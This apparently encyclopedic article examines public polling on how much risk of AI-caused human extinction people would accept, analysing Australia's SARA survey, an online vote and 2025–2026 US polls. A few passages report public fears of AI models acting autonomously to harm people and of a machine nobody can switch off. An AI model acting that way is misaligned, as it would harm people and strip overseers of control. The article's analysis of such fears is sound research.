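# Public polling on tolerable probabilities of AI-caused human extinction

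## What it means to ask how much extinction risk is acceptable

Some surveys ask people how large a chance of an AI-caused disaster they would accept in return for AI's potential benefits. Polls more often ask how likely people think such a disaster is. In the 2025 Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA), University of Queensland researchers asked 933 Australians whether they would accept a 1 per cent risk of global catastrophe if AI solved climate change and lengthened lives by 20 years. Half would not, according to *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026).

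That refusal reflects what people would agree to, which is separate from both what they believe will happen and what specialists believe will happen. Someone who thinks AI is nearly harmless can turn the bargain down on principle, and so can someone who expects the worst.

### Three quantities

The *tolerable probability* is the highest chance of a stated disaster that a person says they would accept, given what they get in return. For the bargain above, half of the Australian respondents put theirs below 1 per cent. The *estimated probability* is how likely a person thinks the disaster is, whether or not they would accept it. Experts' estimates need to be kept separate from the public's, because people often treat the experts' as the best available guess at the real danger. These experts are mostly AI researchers and "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting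 tournaments. Noetel puts forecasters' estimates of catastrophic AI risk at 2 to 12 per cent by 2100. People informally call anyone's estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster p(doom).

People confuse the three quantities because all of them are expressed as percentages. An invented respondent, Anna, thinks there is a 15 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction this century. The most she would accept is 0.1 per cent, yet she uses a chatbot every day at work. Her answers are consistent because she can believe a risk exists without agreeing to it. Her chatbot use is consistent with them too, since it has almost no effect on the extinction risk and giving it up would inconvenience her without making her safer. A journalist who mistook the 15 per cent for her limit would overstate her tolerance by a factor of 150, and an economist who took her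 daily use as consent to the risk would also be wrong.

Suppose Anna has a colleague, Ben, who would also accept a risk of at most 0.1 per cent but thinks the actual risk is 0.01 per cent. Anna wants AI development stopped and Ben wants it to continue, though their tolerance is identical. If both then read that experts put the risk at 2 per cent, and believed it, Ben would want development stopped too, even though his limit hadn't changed. Anna would be much less frightened than before but would still find the risk twenty times too high.

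Safety engineers routinely make the same separation. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a risk threshold as a limit on how much estimated risk is acceptable. Analysts produce the estimate, and a company or regulator compares it with a limit fixed beforehand. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) likewise places the choice of acceptance criteria before the risk assessment. The limit is set first because anyone who already knows the estimate can pick a limit to fit it. Better measurement cannot supply the limit either. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically, leaves the acceptable failure rate to public deliberation, arguing that engineers cannot settle it among themselves.

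A high estimate of a risk's probability does not by itself make the risk unacceptable. Mandel (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, treats the probabilities that experts and the public give as evidence of how they perceive the danger, and adds that a rational choice about a technology has to weigh its benefits as well as its harms.

### What a bare percentage leaves out

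A figure such as 2 per cent means little until four things accompany it: an outcome, a period, a baseline and a benefit.

Extinction means the death of every human being, while "catastrophe" is broader and its definition varies by study. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, defined a catastrophic outcome as something like more than a million deaths or more than US$100 billion in financial loss. A single severe hurricane can exceed that financial threshold. The AI researchers surveyed for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gave a probability for extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, so a researcher who expected everyone to survive under the control of machines could still have given a high number. Neither kind of figure should be read as a probability of extinction. Nor should the risk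 people accept for a catastrophe be read as the risk they accept for extinction, because a person might accept a 1 per cent chance of a loss the size of a hurricane's but no risk of extinction.

The period does more to change the impression than people tend to expect. If the danger is the same every year, a probability *P* over *n* years corresponds to a yearly probability of

1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*).

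A 2 per cent risk over the 75 years from 2025 to 2100 is equivalent to a constant annual risk of 1 − 0.98^(1/75), or about 0.027 per cent, which is 1 chance in 3,700 each year. Many people would find the first figure alarming but not the second, though both describe the same risk. Conversely, a risk of 1 per cent a year adds up to 53 per cent over 75 years. Noetel's account of the SARA bargain gives no period, and a respondent who imagined a single 1 per cent gamble was considering a much smaller risk than one who imagined 1 per cent every year.

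The formula assumes the same risk every year, which may be wrong for AI. If the whole 2 per cent fell within one decade of rapid development, the yearly chance would be about 1 in 500 during that decade and zero afterwards. Some studies also set no end date. The AI researchers each saw one of three wordings, only one of which limited the question to the next 100 years.

Comparisons with other technologies are also complicated because regulators often measure exposure in units other than calendar time. Koessler and colleagues cite the American aviation rule, under which failures that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. They also cite the British nuclear rule, under which a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year. Over 75 years, the nuclear limit comes to about 0.75 per cent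 for one plant. Noetel puts airline passengers' risk of death at about 1 in 30 million per flight. At that rate, a passenger would have to take some 600,000 flights, or 22 a day for 75 years, to accumulate a 2 per cent risk. How much more dangerous AI appears than flying therefore depends heavily on how many flights are compared with a century of AI risk. A plane crash also differs from extinction in that the rest of humanity survives.

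Depending on the baseline, a figure can mean the total risk of extinction or only the part that AI adds. In a 2023 poll, the survey company YouGov listed AI with eight other possible causes of human extinction, in part to avoid biasing respondents against AI. Someone who puts the total chance of extinction at 5 per cent may attribute nearly all of it to AI or nearly none. Mandel raises the possibility that advanced AI might also help avert some other calamity. The total risk could then fall while AI's share of it rose. A limit can apply to the added risk alone. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a rule that the likelihood of a certain harm must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points.

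A limit on added risk needs a fixed baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that AI developers measure added risk against different baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and their competitors' models. If a rule lets each new model add 0.1 percentage points to the previous model's risk, ten successive models could raise the risk by a full percentage point while all complying with the rule.

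The benefit is whatever people receive for running the risk. Koessler and colleagues define risk only by the likelihood and severity of harm, and consider the benefit when choosing how much risk to accept. If a survey question omits the benefit, the answer is nearly automatic, because nobody has a reason to accept any chance of extinction for nothing. A person can consistently accept a higher risk for twenty more years of life than for a slightly better chatbot. It also matters who receives the benefit, since an 80-year-old and a 20-year-old might value longer lives and a safe future for later generations quite differently.

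### Four ways to put the question

The most direct method is to ask respondents for a *free numerical limit*, the highest chance of the disaster they would accept. This measures tolerable probability itself, provided that people can tell 0.1 per cent from 0.001 per cent and that the questionnaire lets them enter such numbers. Some questionnaires do not. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) had respondents estimate the chance of extinction from AI within a decade or two on a slider that started at 0 and moved in steps of 1 per cent. The question was about estimates, not limits, but a respondent could not have entered a limit of 0.1 per cent on that slider.

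Some numerical thresholds measure priority rather than the limit of acceptable risk. For *Beliefs about the end of humanity* (2024), researchers asked people in the United States and China about extinction in general, including how high the chance would have to be before preventing it became society's very highest priority. A person can find a 1 per cent chance of extinction intolerable and still think something else should come first.

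A *safety benchmark question* asks whether AI should be as safe as a familiar technology. SARA used commercial aviation. This kind of question measures which safety standard people think should apply to AI, without requiring them to do arithmetic with small numbers. Ziosi and colleagues describe a similar principle in European transport regulation, under which a new system may bring no more risk than the existing state of the art. But to convert a benchmark into a probability, a researcher has to choose between flights, flight-hours and years on the respondent's behalf.

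In a *trade-off question*, such as the one that opened this section, respondents weigh a stated risk against a stated benefit or delay. Each answer shows whether a person would accept that particular trade, but not the highest risk they would tolerate, since someone who refuses a 1 per cent risk might have a limit of 0.9 per cent or of zero. Researchers can narrow the range by repeating the question with different risks. Answers to questions about delay need more careful interpretation. SARA respondents also considered whether to hold back advanced AI for ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Someone who favours the delay is willing to accept a wait for greater safety, but might have tolerated 5 per cent if no delay had been on offer, and might consider even 0.5 per cent too high.

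Many polls use none of these numbers and instead ask for a *verdict* on policy. The questionnaire with the slider also asked whether society should accelerate AI progress, keep its current rate, slow it down or pause it indefinitely. The September 2026 poll reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise included slowing or stopping AI development among the choices. A verdict shows which policy a person prefers after weighing their estimate, their limit and everything else they consider relevant, including jobs and their opinion of AI companies. It is the easiest form to answer and arguably the closest to how citizens make political choices, but it is also the hardest to trace back to a person's estimate and limit. For example, Anna would vote for a pause because her estimate is high, while a third person with Ben's low estimate might vote for one because his limit is zero.

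### How a panel stands in for a country

Most of these surveys use online panels, pools of people who have signed up to answer questionnaires, often for a small payment. The survey company invites some of them, usually with quotas so that the sample roughly matches the country by age, sex and region. Weighting then corrects for imbalances that remain. If under-35s make up 30 per cent of adults but only 20 per cent of the sample, each young respondent counts as 1.5 people and each older one as 0.875. If 40 per cent of the young and 60 per cent of the old refuse a bargain, the raw refusal rate is 56 per cent and the weighted rate is 54. SARA's 2024 round used a more elaborate method, multilevel regression with poststratification, which uses a statistical model to predict the answer for each combination of traits, such as women over 60 with a degree in Queensland, and then averages the predictions,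 weighted by census counts.

With 933 respondents, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points on either side of a result near 50 per cent, and weighting tends to widen it a little. This margin covers only sampling error. Weights can correct only for traits that both the survey and the census record, so if people who join online panels are more comfortable with technology than others of the same age and education, weighting will not correct for it. The choice of population also matters. YouGov's 2023 poll covered adult US citizens, a slightly different group from adult US residents.

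Even so, a weighted panel is a much better guide to a country's views than a self-selected audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) reports the opinions of one such audience. People who attend an event about AI risk probably differ from those who don't in the attitudes being studied, and census data don't show how many of each a country has.

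## Surveys that ask people to set a limit

Very few surveys have asked the public how much AI risk they would accept. SARA is the fullest example. In its 2025 round, the same 933 Australians answered a safety benchmark question and several trade-off questions, and their answers conflict if taken literally. Almost all of them wanted AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, but about half did not refuse a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, which is 300,000 times the risk of dying on a flight.

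### How the Australian survey worked

University of Queensland researchers first ran SARA between 18 January and 5 February 2024, with 1,141 adults recruited from a commercial online panel. The money came from a fund within effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people regard AI as one of the greatest dangers to humanity. This funding is a reason to examine the questions closely, but it doesn't make the answers wrong.

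The 2025 results come from a technical report that the team compiled on 26 November that year, according to the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026). Noetel, a psychologist at the university, presented them to general readers two months later. His article paraphrases the questions and omits the answer options, the weighting and the definition of a catastrophic risk. Because the weighting is missing, the margins of error in the table below assume a simple random sample.

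| What respondents considered | Cost or benefit mentioned by Noetel | Result | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI at least as safe as commercial aviation | None | 94% wanted this | ±1.5 points |
| Delaying advanced AI to cut catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5% | A 10-year wait | 80% in favour | ±2.6 points |
| A longer delay | A 50-year wait | A majority in favour | Percentage not given |
| A 1% catastrophic risk | Climate change solved and lives 20 years longer | About half refused | ±3.2 points |

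### What the benchmark question measured

Noetel writes that 94 per cent of Australians "expect" AI systems to meet or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation. "Expect" probably means "demand" here rather than "predict", since only 23 per cent of the sample trusted technology companies to ensure AI safety. The 94 per cent includes both people who would be content with aviation's level of safety and people who want AI to be safer than that.

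It is less clear whether respondents had a number in mind. Noetel gives the risk of death as 1 in 30 million per flight, and total deaths as about 150 a year, but doesn't say whether the questionnaire showed either figure. If it did, nearly everyone endorsed an extremely strict numerical standard. If it didn't, they endorsed whatever level of safety they associate with flying, and their guesses about the danger of a flight may have differed a hundredfold.

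"Safety standards" is also ambiguous. It can mean a low death rate or the rules that help produce one, such as aircraft certification, pilot licensing and independent accident investigation. Someone can want rules like these for AI without having a view about the right death rate.

The question also does not seem to have mentioned any trade-off. Respondents who disagreed would have had to say that AI should be allowed to be more dangerous than an airliner, with no benefit offered in return, so near-unanimous agreement is unsurprising. Demands for safety standards can attract overwhelming support elsewhere too. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86 per cent of US respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

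### What the delay questions measured

The 80 per cent who favoured a ten-year delay preferred waiting for AI with a 0.5 per cent risk to having it sooner with a 5 per cent risk. For them, removing 4.5 percentage points of risk was worth a wait of at least ten years, or 0.45 points per year. The other 20 per cent did not necessarily accept a 5 per cent risk, since some may have been undecided and others may have found even 0.5 per cent too high and wanted no advanced AI at all.

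Majority support for a 50-year delay is in some ways more striking, because a 40-year-old who agrees to it will be 90 when the wait ends and so will personally miss most of the benefits. Noetel does not say how much this longer delay would reduce the risk. If the reduction was the same 4.5 points, most respondents thought it was worth waiting a year for each 0.09-point reduction, or about 1 chance in 1,100.

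However, respondents may have underestimated what they would lose by waiting. As Noetel describes the question, it gave the length of the delay but did not list what people would miss in the meantime, such as new medicines or higher incomes. A respondent who expected AI to cure their own illness would have seen a 50-year delay as a much greater loss than one who thought of AI mainly as a better chatbot. Because we don't know what losses respondents had in mind, we can't tell how much they were willing to give up for safety.

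### What the bargain measured

Refusing the bargain had a much more visible downside, since the half who refused gave up a solution to climate change and 20 years of extra life. If everyone either accepted or refused, an even split puts the median respondent's tolerable probability at roughly 1 per cent for this bargain, which is low but well above zero. The median would be lower if the questionnaire allowed people to say they were unsure. For example, if 50 per cent refused, 30 per cent accepted and 20 per cent could not decide, refusers would make up 62.5 per cent of those with an opinion, and the median limit in that group would be below 1 per cent.

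Noetel's account of the bargain leaves the size of the catastrophe open, which makes a large difference. One Australian expert assessment called a harm "severe" if it killed 200 to 1,000 Australians a year and "catastrophic" above that, or above $20 billion in economic damage, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps*. The international study of 272 experts started at about a million deaths. Multiplying each death toll by 1 per cent gives the average number of deaths that the bargain would involve:

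- 10 deaths, if the catastrophe kills 1,000 people
- 10,000 deaths, if it kills a million
- about 80 million deaths, if it kills everyone.

A respondent who pictured the smallest of these could accept the bargain while holding an exceptionally strict limit on extinction.

The answers are also hard to interpret because one of the benefits, solving climate change, itself reduces danger. In SARA's 2024 round, Australians judged climate change a more likely cause of human extinction than AI. For a respondent who thinks climate change has a 3 per cent chance of ending in global catastrophe, the bargain would remove a 3 per cent risk and add a 1 per cent risk, so she could accept it out of caution alone. A respondent who expects governments to solve climate change anyway would gain only the 20 extra years of life. Both would count as willing to take a 1 per cent risk from AI, although only the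 second would be accepting a higher overall risk in return for something else.

To separate these motives, researchers would have to offer each benefit to a different group. If many more people accepted the risk for the climate benefit alone than for longer lives alone, answers to the combined offer would mostly have reflected how people compare one danger with another.

### Why the benchmark and the bargain seem to conflict

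If every respondent answered both questions, many people gave both of the conflicting answers, so a split between cautious and adventurous respondents can't explain the conflict. In the sample, 94 per cent chose the aviation benchmark and about 50 per cent did not refuse the bargain. Even if all of the 6 per cent who did not choose the benchmark were among those who did not refuse, at least 44 per cent of the sample, or about 410 people, gave both answers. Some of them may have been undecided about the bargain, but the rest asked for AI to be as safe as flying and also accepted a 1 per cent risk.

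The factor of 300,000 compares the risk of a single flight with the full 1 per cent risk. Someone who takes four flights a year for 75 years has a combined risk of death of about 1 in 100,000 over those 300 flights, and 1 per cent is 1,000 times that. For a pilot who makes 20,000 flights in a career, the combined risk is about 1 in 1,500, and 1 per cent is still 15 times that. So if the comparison is one person's chance of death, no ordinary amount of flying makes the two answers equal.

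Comparing total deaths gives a different result. At 150 deaths a year, commercial aviation would kill 11,250 people in 75 years. A 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe that kills a million people amounts to slightly fewer deaths on average, 10,000. On that definition of catastrophe, a person could accept the bargain and still sincerely want AI to be as safe as aviation. If the catastrophe is extinction, the average is about 7,000 times aviation's total, and the two answers conflict. Hardly any respondents will have done this arithmetic. It shows only that whether the two answers contradict each other can depend on the missing definition of catastrophe.

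One plausible explanation is that respondents used aviation to stand for strict oversight, which fits their other answers well. Asked to choose, 74 per cent worried that the government would regulate AI too little and 26 per cent that it would regulate too much. 83 per cent thought regulation already lagged behind the technology. About nine in ten said that mandatory safety testing, independent audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which all have counterparts in aviation, would increase their trust. *Australians support AI innovation, but safety must come first* (Calabrese, 2026) describes a similar attitude in a January 2026 survey by the philanthropic Minderoo Foundation, in which Australians wanted guardrails but did not oppose innovation. Minderoo used the survey in its campaign for safer AI, so it is weaker support than SARA's own answers.

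Respondents who gave those answers may still have had a number in mind, because someone who wanted a risk of 1 in 30 million would also want audits and stricter regulation. A better test would replace aviation with another regulated technology with a very different death rate, such as cars. If 94 per cent also wanted AI to be at least as safe as cars, and far fewer insisted that it be safer, people would apparently be naming a familiar standard without much regard to its death rate.

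Another explanation is the size of the benefits. Support for caution was 94 per cent when no cost was mentioned, 80 per cent when safety meant a ten-year wait, 72 per cent when the question was whether the government should put managing risks ahead of driving innovation, and about half when safety meant giving up climate safety and 20 years of life. People who care a great deal about safety but will give some of it up for a large enough reward would answer roughly this way. They could consistently treat aviation's record as the right standard for ordinary products and still make an exception for a benefit as large as 20 years of life.

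But the questions differed in more than what people would have to give up. One asked about a standard, another about a delay and another about a gamble, and the stated risks differed too. The question about a standard concerned "AI systems", which may have made people think of a self-driving car or a medical program, while the gamble concerned a danger to the whole world. Someone could consistently demand that each product be as safe as an airliner and accept a larger risk once for the sake of everyone's future. The fall from 94 per cent to about half could reflect any of these differences. To isolate the effect of benefits, researchers would have to keep the 1 per cent risk and vary only the reward.

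Respondents may also not have distinguished between small probabilities. If 1 per cent and 1 in 30 million both feel "very unlikely", the two answers don't contradict each other, because neither sets a real limit. SARA doesn't clearly test this. Support for cutting the risk from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent might show that people understood the difference between the two numbers, or only that they approved of a reduction. A clearer test would ask different groups to consider risks of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 per cent in return for the same benefits. If the groups refused at the same rate, insensitivity to the numbers would be the best explanation.

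Some people may not have believed the stated risk. In October 2025, the polling company Roy Morgan asked 1,413 Australians by text message whether AI presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades. Twenty-five per cent said yes, up from 20 per cent in 2023, and 75 per cent said no. A person who considers the danger imaginary might accept SARA's bargain because they see only benefits. Their answer would then reflect their near-zero estimate of the risk rather than the probability of extinction they would tolerate.

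Disbelief can't explain everything, though. If most people had ignored the stated risks, it would be odd for 80 per cent to support waiting ten years to reduce one of them. Roy Morgan's question was also narrower than SARA's, covering only extinction within 20 years. Someone who answered no might still fear an AI-assisted pandemic or a disaster later in the century. People who think the chance of extinction is 1 in 1,000 may well answer no too when the only other option is yes.

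SARA's results give the most support to the view that the aviation answer expresses a demand for strict oversight. They are consistent with the view that large benefits change people's minds, but don't establish it, and they don't test how well the public understands small probabilities. The bargain question is the better guide to a numerical limit because it stated a number and a trade-off, although it didn't define the catastrophe. Noetel's headline claim that AI is 4,000 times riskier than Australians want treats the aviation answer as a number, so it relies heavily on the more ambiguous of the two questions.

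He also concludes that even the lowest expert estimate, 2 per cent, far exceeds what the public will tolerate. That follows for the half who refused the bargain, as long as the experts and the respondents mean the same kind of catastrophe and the benefits are no greater than those in the bargain. SARA provides no upper limit for the other half, who might have accepted 2 per cent or no more than 1 per cent.

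The delay answers are easier to reconcile with the bargain. Since 80 per cent of the sample favoured the ten-year delay and about 50 per cent did not refuse the 1 per cent risk, at least 30 per cent must have done both. A person with a limit of 2 per cent would reject a 5 per cent risk and wait for it to fall to 0.5 per cent, but would accept a 1 per cent risk for a good enough reward. Support for the 50-year delay can also be reconciled with the bargain. If only a narrow majority favoured that delay, nearly all of them could have been people who refused the bargain.

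### Whether Australians are typical

Australians seem to be unusually sceptical about AI. In an international survey published by Melbourne Business School, only 30 per cent of them believed that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, the lowest share in any country surveyed. Sixty-two per cent were worried about AI, while 45 per cent were optimistic. Fifty-four per cent thought AI systems were technically capable and provided a helpful service, but only 41 per cent considered them safe and secure.

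Australians' scepticism about AI's benefits doesn't show that people in other countries would refuse SARA's bargain less often, though they may. That scepticism concerns what AI will deliver, and the bargain stipulated that it would solve climate change and lengthen lives. An Australian who doubts AI companies' promises might accept the risk once those promises are guaranteed, while an American who expects great things from AI anyway might see no reason to run an extra risk for them. Only asking the same question in several countries could settle this. Translating the question would be easier than recruiting representative panels, which is harder in some countries than in others.

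### Near neighbours in other countries

Surveys other than SARA come close to asking people for a limit but don't quite do so. The study of Americans and Chinese, for instance, asked for a priority threshold instead. Respondents in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* estimated the likelihood of extinction and rated its impact on society. Multiplying the two gives a rough score for how serious a person thinks the danger is, but it doesn't measure how serious a danger they would accept.

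*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options whose features vary at random. Respondents compared two proposed regulations, chose the one they preferred, and rated their support for each. One regulation might aim to strengthen people's safety against AI harms and operate internationally, while the other might aim to strengthen technological innovation and operate nationally. Each respondent made nine such choices, three in each of three areas of AI use. Because the features vary independently, researchers can estimate how much each one adds to a proposal's popularity separately from the others.

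In that form, the experiment shows whether people prefer safety or innovation as an aim, but it does not put a figure on the risk. It could be adapted to measure a trade-off if each package included a probability of extinction, say 0.01, 0.1 or 1 per cent, and a benefit, say 0, 10 or 20 extra years of life. Suppose that raising the risk from 0.1 to 1 per cent made people 12 percentage points less likely to choose a package, and that adding ten years of life made them 12 points more likely to choose it. The two changes would then roughly cancel out across the sample as a whole. Respondents would not have to state a limit, which is an advantage if people find it hard to come up with tiny percentages themselves.

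An average of this kind can hide people who would not accept any risk of extinction for any benefit. If a fifth of respondents always chose the package with the lower risk, whatever the benefits, the average for the whole sample could still look as though respondents were trading risk against benefits. To find these people, researchers would need to examine each respondent's choices and also allow respondents to reject both packages. Without that option, a respondent who finds a 0.1 per cent risk intolerable must still choose it over 1 per cent, and so appears to accept it.

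American polls in autumn 2026 described the danger mainly in words. About two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Quinnipiac found 73 per cent concerned about a potential threat to human survival, and CBS News reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. These headline results cannot be converted into tolerable probabilities, because "moderate" might mean 1 per cent to one person and 30 per cent to another, and people can be concerned about a risk they would still accept.

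### An online vote on utopia or extinction

One website presents the gamble far more bluntly than SARA did. Visitors imagine that experts know how to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The experts are confident that it has a 90 per cent chance of producing a utopia and a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. In the utopia, all diseases are cured, people live as long as they want, and everyone is richer than the richest person alive today. The experts will build the superintelligence only if a majority of the world votes yes.

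The website's question avoids some of SARA's problems, because "extinction" needs no further definition and the question specifies the benefits. But like SARA's bargain, it doesn't measure the highest risk a person would accept. The two results can't be compared directly, because the website's risk and reward are both larger. Someone could, without contradiction, refuse a 1 per cent risk for 20 extra years of life and accept a 10 per cent risk for an unlimited lifespan.

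The website's ballot also leaves out the option of waiting ten years for a safer technology, which 80 per cent of Australians in SARA favoured. Voters can only say yes or no to building the technology at the stated odds. Some people who vote no would presumably vote yes if another decade of research reduced the risk to 0.5 per cent. Others might vote yes only because they assume that refusing means losing the utopia for good. An option to wait would separate both groups from people who would vote yes or no even if they could wait.

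The website cannot measure public opinion in any case, because its voters select themselves. The March 2026 survey at Harvard illustrates how much self-selection can matter. It asked the audience at a talk, based on a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 93 per cent of the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk had agreed beforehand. In a YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters in July 2023, 70 per cent agreed with the same wording. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, only about 40 per cent did, more than 50 percentage points below the audience at the same university. Self-selection may not explain the whole gap between the audience and the voters, because AI advanced a great deal between the two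 surveys.

More votes would not solve the problem. Suppose that 40 per cent of a country would vote yes to the gamble, but AI enthusiasts share the link, and yes voters are twice as likely as no voters to take part. The yes side would then get four votes for every three on the no side, and win with 57 per cent. A million votes would reduce the random error in that figure, but it would still be about 17 points too high.

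The page also tells visitors that prominent AI researchers and executives have put the risk of catastrophe at roughly 10 to 25 per cent. The Harvard event suggests that such information can change what people believe. Among the 15 attendees who had previously heard only a little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimate of the risk after a session of about an hour, and none lowered it. Nobody measured whether the attendees' limits on acceptable risk changed as well. A visitor to the website might take the quoted figures as a warning and vote no, or might conclude that the world already faces a 10 per cent risk without any guarantee of utopia, and vote yes because the gamble looks better than the alternative.

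## National polls that ask whether the danger is worth running

National polls rarely ask how much risk of extinction people would tolerate, but they do show how many people see a danger and what they want done about it. In polls from 2025 and 2026, nearly all of them American, many people see a real danger, but most of them prefer strict rules to a ban when offered both. They may be willing to tolerate some risk of extinction, but their answers fit at least as well with a belief that strict rules would remove the risk.

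### The warnings of September 2026

Several of these polls followed an unusual run of warnings from inside the AI industry. On 8 September 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic publicly acknowledged a chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) quotes one of them, Jacob Coxon: "No other human activity poses this level of danger." The same week, an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives", according to *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay urging the top American AI companies to slow down together. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, endorsed the idea.

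President Trump opposed a slowdown because he feared that China would gain an advantage. The dispute was therefore already political when pollsters began calling.

Public First polled 2,064 US adults online for Politico on 13–15 September, days after the first warnings. CBS News published a poll on 18 September, and Quinnipiac University published one on 30 September. About half of Public First's respondents thought that AI leaders who said the technology could kill everyone believed what they were saying, while 26 per cent thought the leaders were marketing their products. People who had just heard such warnings, and mostly found them sincere, may have rated the danger higher than they would have in a quieter month.

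The warnings mainly concerned AI that nobody has built yet. Scribner notes that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged existing systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. Someone can therefore take the warnings seriously, be content with today's chatbots and object only to future systems.

### How many people see a danger

Public First asked respondents to rate the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune, 17 per cent called it "almost certain", 20 per cent significant and 26 per cent moderate. These add up to 63 per cent, which news reports rounded up to two-thirds. A further 22 per cent saw a very small risk or none, and the remaining 15 per cent gave none of these answers.

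In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 38 per cent were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Twenty-five per cent had little or no concern. CBS News found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

Other questions produced much lower figures. The Argument, an American magazine, surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. In August 2025, YouGov asked 1,128 US citizens to pick up to three causes most likely to lead to human extinction (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Sixteen per cent picked robots or AI, compared with 55 per cent for nuclear war, 34 per cent for climate change and 26 per cent for a pandemic.

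The same public could give all these figures, from 16 to 73 per cent. Anna, the invented respondent who puts the chance of extinction at 15 per cent, would be very concerned and might well call the risk significant, but she would not call extinction likely. If she feared nuclear war, climate change and pandemics even more, she would not name AI among the three most likely causes.

People who fear for human survival also don't all fear the same thing. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52 per cent said people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent said autonomous AI agents harming it. Someone who mainly fears terrorists with an AI-designed virus may find it easier to imagine effective rules than someone who fears a machine that nobody can switch off.

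### What changed and what did not

Only questions repeated in the same words can show whether these worries are growing. Pew Research Center (2026) has repeatedly asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in the summer of 2023. It then hardly changed, at 51 per cent in 2024, 50 per cent in 2025 and 52 per cent in June 2026.

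YouGov's results were similarly stable. In March 2025, 54 per cent of Americans described themselves as cautious about advances in AI and 47 per cent as concerned, according to another questionnaire titled *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Both figures were the same a year later in YouGov's *AI* (2026), but the share who felt sceptical fell from 44 to 38 per cent.

More people now expect AI to be harmful. In April 2025, 44 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. By March 2026, 55 per cent did, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Semafor reported that in polling by Bentley University and Gallup, the share who believed AI does more harm than good rose from 31 per cent to nearly 40 per cent in a year.

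The September warnings do not seem to have added to this rise. At the end of that month, 53 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to do more harm than good, about the same as in March. But the question was about daily life, so people could have become more afraid of extinction without changing their answer.

The share of American liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 per cent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The parties already differed before the warnings. In March 2026, YouGov asked about the end of the human race without naming AI, and 46 per cent of Democrats and 37 per cent of Republicans were concerned that "a technology" would cause it. The rise among liberals took place over three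 years in which AI improved enormously, so it can't be used to measure the effect of a single week of warnings.

In Britain, YouGov responded to the same week's news by publishing *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. The increase may reflect worry about jobs rather than extinction.

### A danger that few voters put first

The Argument also asked voters to name their two top issues, and only 6 per cent named AI. Of all voters, 27 per cent thought extinction likely, including 25 per cent who did not name AI, which leaves about 2 per cent who did. People who thought AI would probably end humanity were therefore only slightly more likely than everyone else to name it as a top issue (roughly 7 per cent compared with 5 or 6 per cent).

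The claim in Jain's title that these voters "don't care" is too strong. Respondents could name only two issues as the most important, so a voter who chose rent and health care may still care about AI. In a Fox News poll published on 28 May, a day before The Argument's interviews began, 77 per cent of registered voters thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara, 2026). The two results are compatible because respondents to the Fox News poll could call any number of problems urgent.

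Jain, who directs political data at the magazine, argues that the danger remains theoretical for voters until they see AI's effects in their own lives. He points out that voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI. If he is right, many people who say extinction is likely agree with the idea when a pollster brings it up but don't otherwise plan around it.

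Low priority among voters is weak evidence that they tolerate the risk, since they may think no candidate is likely to reduce it. In October 2026, a poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research found that few Americans thought either major party had an advantage in handling AI (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

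Voters' priorities may also be changing. In another poll, taken a week after The Argument's interviews, 74 per cent of likely voters expected AI to become a more important political issue.

### Slowing down, pausing and stopping

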